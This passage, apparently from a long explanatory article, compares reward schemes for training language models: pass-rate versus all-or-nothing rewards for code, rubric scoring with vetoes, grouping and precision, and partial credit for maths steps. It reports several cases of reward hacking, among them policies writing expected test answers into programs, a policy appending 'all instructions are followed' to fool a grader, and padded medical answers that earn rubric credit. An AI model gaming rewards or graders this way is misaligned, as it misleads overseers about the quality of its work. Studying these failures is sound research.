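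A pass-rate reward would be harder to exploit in this way, because "0" earns credit only on tests where it is the right answer. But when Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave credit for passing just the public tests, which appear in the prompt, the models often learned to write the expected answers directly into their programs.

DeepCoder, an open-weight coding model released in 2025, was trained with an all-or-nothing reward. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that this stops the model from printing memorized answers to public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. For problems with many tests, the grader used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*.

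A binary reward is still only as strict as its tests. If the prime-number problem had no tests with primes, a program that always prints "No" would get full marks under either reward. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder, found that several popular problem collections had flawed or missing tests, and kept only problems whose official solutions passed every test. That check removes problems with wrong tests but cannot reveal missing tests, so they also required a minimum number of tests, which The Decoder gives as five.

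DeepCoder-14B-Preview's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6% after training with an all-or-nothing reward. This shows that such a reward can work well, but not that partial credit would have done worse. According to Agentica's description page for the model, the developers filtered some of the problems before training to keep them at a suitable difficulty. Filtering out problems that the policy can't solve removes much of the need for partial credit.

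### Making easy tests count for less

Wang and colleagues agree that the plain pass rate can do worse than a binary reward, but they think weighting the tests better can fix this. They point out that most tests are easy. On 53% of the TACO problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that Qwen3-8B's programs passed each one over 80% of the time before training.

Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, so its pass rate is 0.9. Program B passes both hard tests but fails six easy ones because it mishandles a single special case, so its pass rate is 0.7. If the reward is the pass rate, A earns more than B, although only B has solved the difficult part.

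The method that Wang and colleagues propose, VeRPO, gives test j this weight:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\alpha \rho_j)}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

- ρ_j (rho) is the share of programs in the rollout group that pass test j.
- N̂(ρ_j) is roughly the number of tests with a similar share, including test j itself.
- α (alpha) sets how much extra weight goes to tests that few programs pass.
- δ (delta) is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

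The division makes the 18 easy tests together count as much as the 2 hard ones. Before any extra weight for difficulty, A scores 1 for the easy tests and 0 for the hard ones. B scores 12/18 for the easy tests and 1 for the hard ones, a total of 1.67, so B now earns the higher reward. The extra weight for difficulty widens B's lead.

The distortion comes from tests that most programs in the group pass but some fail. Tests that every program passes don't matter under either scheme, because they raise every reward by the same amount.

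VeRPO also adds a separate binary reward for passing every test and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two settings. When the model had one attempt at each problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of 1.3 points over six benchmarks. When the model had up to four attempts and saw the test results after each, the average gain was 3.1 points, and the gain on Codeforces problems was 8.8 points.

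The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives their success rates with up to four attempts.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a binary reward | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Plain pass rate only | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Extra weight for hard tests only | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's test weights only | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without credit for individual tests | 30.6% | 34.7% |
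| Full VeRPO | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Credit for individual tests accounts for 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.9-point gain over ordinary GRPO on Codeforces. Without that credit, VeRPO still scored 3.1 points higher than GRPO. The remaining differences between the two include leaving out the division and giving a higher reward for succeeding in fewer attempts.

The weights mattered too. When Wang and colleagues combined the binary reward with either of the two simpler kinds of test credit, the policy scored between 35% and 36% on Codeforces, hardly better than the 34.7% with no test credit.

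The gain may have been larger in that setting because the policy had several attempts. A binary reward for the final result treats all four attempts alike, while partial credit for passing tests can identify which revision improved the program. In the single-attempt setting that Li and colleagues studied, the gain was small, and VeRPO's other changes may have produced part of it.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, bases its scoring scheme on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where problems have subtasks worth separate marks. Subtasks often limit the size of the input so that a slow but correct program can earn some marks. The developers similarly sorted each problem's tests into difficulty levels, according to how often several models passed them. In their "soft" scheme, each test earns an equal share of its level's marks. In their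 "strict" scheme, a program earns a level's marks only if it passes every test in that level and in all the easier ones.

The strict scheme is more interesting because it gives no reward for a few lucky passes. *MiMo* compares both schemes with a baseline in a chart but gives no figures for the difference. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 52.3% to 57.8% over all of its reinforcement learning, which also included 100,000 mathematics problems, so the rise can't be attributed to the reward scheme alone. Li and colleagues tested a weighted reward that resembles the soft scheme, but did not test the strict one. They call their version an approximation because Xiaomi has not published all the details.

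### Starting from zero

The strongest evidence for rewarding the pass rate comes from a task that the policy could not do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen it before. In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

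Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them in three ways:

- With a binary reward, the policy learned nothing, because no program ever passed all its tests.
- With the pass rate, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- With the pass rate first and the binary reward afterwards, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then shot up, and the trained policy could solve all the test problems.

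The pass rate was therefore useful early in training, though it was a poor final goal. Each training step used 768 programs, so at one success in 10,000, a fully correct program would appear about once every 13 steps. That is rare enough to explain the long wait, but those successes give the binary reward something to reinforce, which it never had when the policy started from zero.

Li and colleagues used almost the same two-stage method and gained nothing from it, likely in part because their policies did not need the warm-up. *MiMo* reports that the DeepSeek model they used scored 37.6% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems before any further training, so a binary reward would have had plenty of successes to reinforce from the start.

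A binary reward can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write Fortran using a binary reward and groups of 32 samples. Before training, the model solved its training problems only 0.09% of the time. After training, it solved 15% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from about zero. They also put some advice about Fortran in the training prompts, which is another way to help a model get its first successes without changing the reward.

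This doesn't explain why the pass rate failed to help with the hundreds of problems that neither of Li and colleagues' runs ever solved. The difference may be in the tasks. All the problems in Sun and colleagues' experiment need much the same strategy, so a policy that discovers it on one problem can use it on the other 741. Competition problems need many different algorithms, so a lucky success on one may not help much with the next. The tests may also be less informative when a problem depends on a single key idea, because a program without that idea can still pass the small or simple cases.

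The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how the developer uses the credit. Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit with either GRPO or RLOO. When Wang and colleagues put GRPO's division back into VeRPO, its Codeforces score dropped from 40.4% to 38.1%, still well above the 31.6% for GRPO with a binary reward. In both experiments with clear gains, the policy also received a binary reward for fully correct programs, either alongside the test credit or after it.

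All these experiments used small models on short, self-contained problems. Li and colleagues note that the results may differ for agents working on large software projects. In those projects, a change can pass most of the tests by leaving the existing code alone, so an agent rewarded for its plain pass rate could score highly for doing nothing.

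## Should a response that meets most of its rubric be rewarded?

No program can test whether medical advice is sound or an essay is well argued. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model check the response against every criterion. A formula then combines the verdicts into a reward.

### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical setup. A strong language model reads a prompt and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a cheaper model decides whether each response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

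$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. This is *compensatory* scoring, because success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. *Conjunctive* scoring requires every criterion, so it multiplies the verdicts:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \prod_j c_j$$

A sum with a *veto* allows compensation among minor criteria only:

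$$r_{\text{veto}} = v \times r_{\text{sum}}$$

The factor v is 0 if the response fails an essential criterion and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading down one arm, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. The only essential one is to tell the user to seek emergency care immediately.

| Response | Weighted sum | Every criterion required | Sum with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
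| Meets nine, omits emergency care | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets nine, omits advice on diet | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Meets six, including emergency care | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If these three responses form a rollout group, their weighted sums average 0.8, so training encourages the dangerous response and discourages the one that meets six criteria. The veto lowers the average to 0.5 and reverses both effects. If a response must meet every criterion to earn a reward, all three score zero and the group produces no update.

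Giving the essential criterion a larger weight helps, but a response can still score well without meeting it. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. One of their sample questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Recommending the right dose is one of seven criteria, and with these weights an answer that recommended the wrong dose but met the other six would score 0.81.

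A veto also needs a rule for essential criteria that a response only partly meets. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two, so a single partial failure doesn't trigger the veto. Vetoes also have drawbacks. If every response in a group triggers the veto, the policy learns nothing from that group, and one mistaken verdict can reduce a good response's reward to zero.

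Even equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. Some graders report how confident they are that a response meets a criterion, instead of a yes or no. Suppose a grader's score for emergency care is 0.6 when the advice is present and 0.4 when it is absent, while its scores for diet are 0.95 and 0.05. Diet advice then changes the reward 4.5 times as much. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "reward gain imbalance" in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, and they tested rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same effect. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75% to 70%, partly because rescaling magnified the grader's errors. Replacing the confidence scores with yes-or-no verdicts reduced the share to 31%, since counting verdicts produces many ties. A correct ranking here orders responses by how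 many criteria each truly meets, so even a perfect ranking would place the table's first response ahead of its third.

### Rewarding only full compliance

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions: an all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and a hybrid that averages the two. One of their sample rubrics checks whether a response recommends five to eight hikes, orders them by duration and formats the headings as requested. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every criterion.

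| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | Developer's standing instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best on average, but it was the only one that matched the test's scoring exactly. The test gives no credit when a response improves from meeting five of eight criteria to meeting seven, although a user might value the improvement.

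The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8, which would put it below the fractional reward. The reported average is identical to the first score, so one of them may be a copying error. The fractional reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by 8 points in one category and fell 11 points below the untrained model in another, and He and colleagues don't explain why. They call the comparison preliminary. It supports the all-or-nothing reward for this test but provides little evidence about how the other two compare.

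They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward makes the policy attend to every criterion instead of a subset. This fits the experiment by Shang and colleagues in which half marks for each of two instructions could leave a model following only the easier one. Their other suggestion is that fractional rewards are noisier because the grader makes mistakes on individual criteria. But mistakes affect all-or-nothing rewards too. If a grader gets each of eight verdicts right 90% of the time, independently, a response that truly meets all eight criteria earns the reward only 43% of the time.

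The strict reward didn't stop the policy from gaming the grader either. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-evaluation and one against responses that end mid-sentence, and found that this fixed the problem. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward, even if it meets all the others.

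### Where fractional rewards helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions. In their baseline, a grader rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best rubric method achieved a relative improvement over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

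In that method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum, so it was closer to holistic marking than to analytic marking. Both this method and the baseline gave partial credit, so the gain shows that written criteria help a grader, not that partial credit beats a binary reward. HealthBench also awards points for each criterion, which favours policies trained to earn points that way, just as the test in *AdvancedIF* favours all-or-nothing training.

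In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, against 37.2% for the full rubric, so the less important criteria seem to have been useful. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so distinguishing between levels of importance didn't help there.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison with binary rewards. The researchers trained a policy on about 10,000 questions from several subjects and tested whether it got final answers right, so the tests did not favour fractional credit. Their rubrics contain factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which check the reasoning. A response earns 1 if it meets all the factual criteria. Otherwise, it earns the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. A correct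 solution that takes an unexpected route can therefore earn full marks.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.7% accuracy after training with the rubric reward, compared with 52.7% with a single rating against a reference answer and 52.3% with a reward for final answers alone. A 3B model averaged 43.6%, 43.4% and 42.9% respectively. The full method, which also had the policy rewrite its best attempt after seeing which criteria that attempt had failed, reached 55.8% on the larger model. The rubric reward alone accounts for 1.4 of the 3.5 points gained over the final-answer reward.

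Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, found a similar gain for questions about images. Their reward combines a binary score for the final answer with a weighted sum over criteria, and a confirmed pitfall, such as a common hallucination, vetoes both. On four tests of general and academic knowledge, an 8B model averaged 66.25 with the answer reward alone and 67.74 with the rubric added. A third version, which averaged 68.04, scored each criterion separately. Where the researchers could find the sentence supporting a criterion, they applied that criterion's credit only to the text up to that point. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, this version scored 62.45, against 61.94 for the answer reward alone. The runs also differed in batch size, and the researchers did not test the veto separately.

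These gains are small, and both experiments still required correct facts or a correct final answer for full marks. The most successful programming experiments also rewarded full correctness. Medical advice and other open-ended tasks usually have no final answer that full marks could depend on.

### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against a weighted sum on such tasks. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one grader and checked that grader's verdicts with three stronger models.

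With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward kept rising while the scores given by three stronger models levelled off. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the mistaken credits, the response met only some parts of a criterion, but the grader's yes-or-no verdict gave it full credit.

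A better grader solved only part of the problem. When strong models graded the responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's to the trained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, in which most criteria reward including certain content and few penalize false or irrelevant additions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts using a weighted sum of criteria. *Coverage*, the HealthBench score under criteria written for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but *appropriateness* fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with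 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task. In urgent medical care, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

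$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here W_k is the total weight of group k, and the product runs over the criteria in that group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which describes a mistake that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose four of the ten chest-pain criteria, including emergency care, are grouped so that a response must meet all four to get credit for any of them. The response that omits emergency care then scores 0.6 instead of 0.9.

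Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Under the weighted sum, learning to meet one more criterion adds 0.1. In the group of four, if the policy meets each of the other three criteria half the time, independently, learning to meet the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, learning the fourth adds 0.29. The policy therefore gets more reward by completing a group than by meeting easy criteria from several.

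The table gives the main medical results, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, four levels of credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
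| ProRubric, one group only | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Length alone does not explain the damage, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording undid about a third of the damage.

Partial credit itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Giving each group of criteria one of four levels of credit worked about as well as giving credit only when all its criteria were met, and so did giving a single overall score for the original rubric. The better methods all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. Putting all the criteria in one group reduced coverage somewhat, probably because about two thirds of the rollout groups then had identical rewards.

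With every reward in the table, the trained model's answers were still far less appropriate than the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up the groups' scores, so extra material still raises the reward, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Training the model to imitate existing responses gave higher appropriateness (66.3) and similar coverage, but lowered accuracy on a separate medical exam by 5.7 points.

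The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing, but they suggest that policies trained on writing may work new material into a piece instead of tacking it on.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Both grouping and vetoes depend on the grader noticing when a response fails a criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this with 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training. It used GPT-5.5 to remove everything that met the criterion, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0%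 of cases, respectively. Some of the credit given after the first deletion could reflect incomplete removal, but the small difference between the two tests for GPT-4o-mini suggests that its verdict often depended little on the required content.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit for asking.

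Fan and Yoon have the grader score three things for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three scores. A remark about regional guidelines might get 1 for satisfaction, but it gets 0 for content because it contains no question, so it earns no credit. This rule still allows partial credit, but a high score on one check cannot make up for a low score on another.

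The full method also revises unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails, and rewards responses from which a small model can answer factual questions. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three small models. Dr. GRPO, a simpler variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, achieved much of that gain, coming within 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2 points of the full method. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

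The evidence checks made a modest separate contribution. Removing them lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and a similar vision model's score by 2.6 points on dental X-ray questions.

### Making padding costly

A response can meet every criterion and still bury the useful advice under pages of unnecessary text. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this by rewarding precision as well as coverage. Precision is the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To judge necessity, a grader identifies the sentences that address each criterion and divides one unit of credit equally among them. If five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth of the credit, and a sentence whose total credit is too low counts as unnecessary.

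The reward, called FORK, is a form of average that stays low if either part is low. In its simplest version, with precision P and coverage C, it is:

$$r = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

A padded response with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.25 scores 0.39, while a focused one with coverage of 0.6 and precision of 0.8 scores 0.69. The weighted sum would instead rank the focused response lower.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare its responses with the untrained model's, without showing it the rubric.

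| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length, relative to untrained | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum, two criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two added criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the sum barely helped, probably because a policy could fail both and make up the lost points on other criteria. He et al. had more success with added criteria under an all-or-nothing reward, which gives a response no credit if it fails any criterion.

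Rewarding a grader's overall preference did almost as well as FORK on win rate, so FORK's main advantage over it was higher coverage. Rewarding a simple average of precision and coverage was less effective than the formula above. It raised precision by 2.1 points but lowered coverage by 6.3, because the policy could make up for missing content by writing less.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses fewer resources to keep a policy from learning a template that fits the rubric. At each training step, it leaves out a random selection of criteria and scores all the responses to a prompt on the rest. This makes the reward less predictable, but a response that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria still averages 0.9.

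Precision doesn't solve the chest-pain problem either. If every sentence in the response is necessary and correct, but none tells the user to seek emergency care, its coverage is 0.9 and its precision is 1, so FORK gives it 0.95. A developer would still need a veto to make that omission decisive.

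## Should a wrong final answer earn credit for being close, or for its correct steps?

Most math problems used in training have a final answer that a program can check. If the model's answer is wrong, a grader can still give credit for how close it is to the correct number, for the correct steps in the working, or for how far those steps brought the model towards a solution.

### Numbers that are nearly right

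Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their reward was 4.0 for the right number, 1.5 for a number within 10% of it, and −0.5 if the grader found no number. A response could earn up to 3.5 more points based on its layout and how many calculation steps it showed.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 20 pens and 3 loose pens, for a total of 243. A policy that ignores the loose pens answers 240 and earns the 1.5 points. A policy that sets up 12 × 20 + 3 correctly but works out 12 × 20 as 340 answers 343 and earns nothing for its final answer. The 10% rule therefore favours the policy that skipped part of the problem over the one that made an arithmetic error.

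The rule also treats the same mistake differently on different problems. An answer that is one too low gets credit if the right answer is 500, but not if it is 5.

Once the other points are added, a near-right number in a perfectly laid-out response earns 5.0, while a right number with no layout or visible steps earns 4.1. If both appear in one rollout group, the wrong answer gets the higher advantage.

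The experiment doesn't show whether credit for closeness helped, because all the algorithms that Chawla and colleagues compared used the same reward. Training also changed accuracy very little. With ordinary GRPO, the larger model finished at 84.6%, the same score the researchers had measured before training. They reported a baseline of 83.1% because they subtracted 1.5 points to allow for the model's sensitivity to the prompt format.

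### A wrong number that reveals the method

Some wrong numbers are strong evidence of how the policy reached them. One problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks how many pairs of integers x and y, each between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so either 3x = −2y, which has 67 solutions in the range, or 4x = 3y, which has 51. Adding these gives 118, but that counts the pair (0, 0) twice, so the right answer is 117.

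A policy that answers 118 has very probably done everything except subtract the overlap. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave that answer a reward of 0.6. For any other wrong answer, a language model checked the working for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The 0.25 was for subtracting the overlap, so without the special rule an answer of 118 would have earned at most 0.35.

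An answer of 118 is informative more because of the mistake behind it, counting (0, 0) twice, than because it is close to 117. If the two sets of solutions had shared forty pairs, the same mistake would have made the answer 40 too high. An answer of 120 would be within 10% of 117, but it shows only that the policy has the rough size right. The British Informatics Olympiad applied the same principle when it gave marks for 72 and none for 83, although 83 was closer to the right answer. The drawback is that someone has to work out the likely mistakes for each problem in advance. The list for the problem with answer 117 was incomplete, since a solver who leaves out (0, 0) altogether gets 116, which is about as good an attempt as 118 but earned no special credit.

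Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with a binary reward and to 92.2% with the graded reward. Both training and testing used only this problem, so the result shows that graded credit can lead a model to an answer it rarely finds, but not that the model became better at mathematics. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the credit for 118 from that of the credit for milestones.

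The result was less encouraging for a second model, which Clay and colleagues trained to avoid the correct solution before applying the graded reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117 in 128 attempts. The researchers interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. However, a policy that answered 118 every time would also earn exactly 0.6, so we can't tell from the average which explanation is right.

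They also tested closeness on a task where the target was a line from a film. The graded reward depended on how many single-character edits would turn the model's output into that line. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced the line 0.5% of the time before training, reached 48.8% with this reward and 10.0% with a binary one. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the line before training, learned nothing from either reward. When the researchers had already taught the smaller model the line, the binary reward worked better, probably because the graded one gave too much credit for inexact versions.

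### Ranking wrong answers below right ones

A trained reward model can compare wrong answers by reading the whole response, so it doesn't have to rely on numerical distance. Its scores are less reliable than a program's check, however, and it may score a persuasive wrong answer above a right one. HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues proposed in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, prevents this by letting the reward model rank answers only within the groups that the checker has called right or wrong. For a wrong answer, the reward is

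$$r = -\alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

- s is the reward model's score for the answer.
- s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the wrong answers in the rollout group.
- α (alpha) sets how far apart the rewards for wrong answers can be.

With α at 0.05, the worst wrong answer gets −0.05 and the best wrong answer gets 0.05. A similar formula spreads the right answers over a narrow range around 1.

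Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers a program can easily check. The table gives the model's average accuracy on four test sets of that kind and on two whose answers are hard to check.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Ranking the wrong answers seems to matter more than ranking the right ones. A version of HERO that ranked only the wrong answers scored 61.4% on the easily checked tests, achieving most of the full method's gain. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

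Some of the answers that HERO ranks as wrong may be right. On 750 sample responses to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. It rejected the other right answers mostly because of their unusual formats. HERO's gains could have come partly from giving such answers more reward. This is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since the largest came from training on problems with easily checked answers, where these mistakes should be rarer.

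The formula can also exaggerate small differences between wrong answers, because it stretches their scores over the full range from −α to α even when the reward model rates them almost the same. A small α limits this effect only in groups that contain a right answer. In groups with only wrong answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel out α.

### The first experiments on grading steps

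In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of grading a language model's answers and grading its steps. They trained two kinds of grader on GSM8K solutions. The *outcome grader* learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right number. The *step grader* learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

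A grader can improve a system by choosing the best of many answers from a fixed policy or by supplying the signal for training a better policy. The researchers reported these two uses separately. For training with the outcome grader, they repeatedly sampled 96 solutions to a problem and taught the policy to imitate the one the grader scored highest. With the step grader, they sampled 96 candidates for each next step and kept the highest-scoring one before moving on.

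The table shows the share of problems with a wrong final answer. All four policies were first trained to imitate human-written solutions. In the last column, the outcome grader picks the answer for the policy trained on final answers and the policy trained with the outcome grader, and the step grader picks it for the other two.

| Further training | One answer | Most common of 96 | Chosen by a grader from 96 |
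|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Right final answers only | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| Outcome grader | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Step grader | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

The first column shows most clearly what the policy learned, because those results don't involve choosing among several answers. In that column, training with the outcome grader worked best, and training with the step grader was hardly better than training on correct final answers. Choosing among answers improved results far more than training did.

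Grading steps had more effect on the reasoning behind right answers. A policy that started from five worked examples and trained only on final answers made a mistake in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 11.4% for the policy that imitated human solutions. These estimates are rough. The first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both human raters had to agree on a mistake. When a grader chose the answer, the rate fell below 5% for the policies in the table, whichever grader it was.

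The two graders may have been more alike than their training suggests. The outcome grader was trained on final-answer labels, but it agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for human verdicts on steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to a correct answer.

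The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a much larger advantage from grading steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they collected about 800,000 human judgments of steps from 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their step grader chose right answers to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

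The two graders were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Their large step grader labeled the solutions in place of people, and grading steps again worked best.

The experiment used both graders only to choose among finished answers, not to train the policy, although these results are often cited as support for rewarding steps. The scoring also gave almost no partial credit, because a solution's score was the probability that *every* step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. If nine steps each get 0.99 and the tenth gets 0.05, the solution scores 0.046. So the step grader was useful mainly because it could find one bad step and reject the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a grader learns more from being told where a solution went wrong than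 from being told only that it is wrong somewhere.

### Credit up to the first mistake

If a grader can find the first mistake, training can encourage the steps before it and discourage the rest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, looked at 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through.

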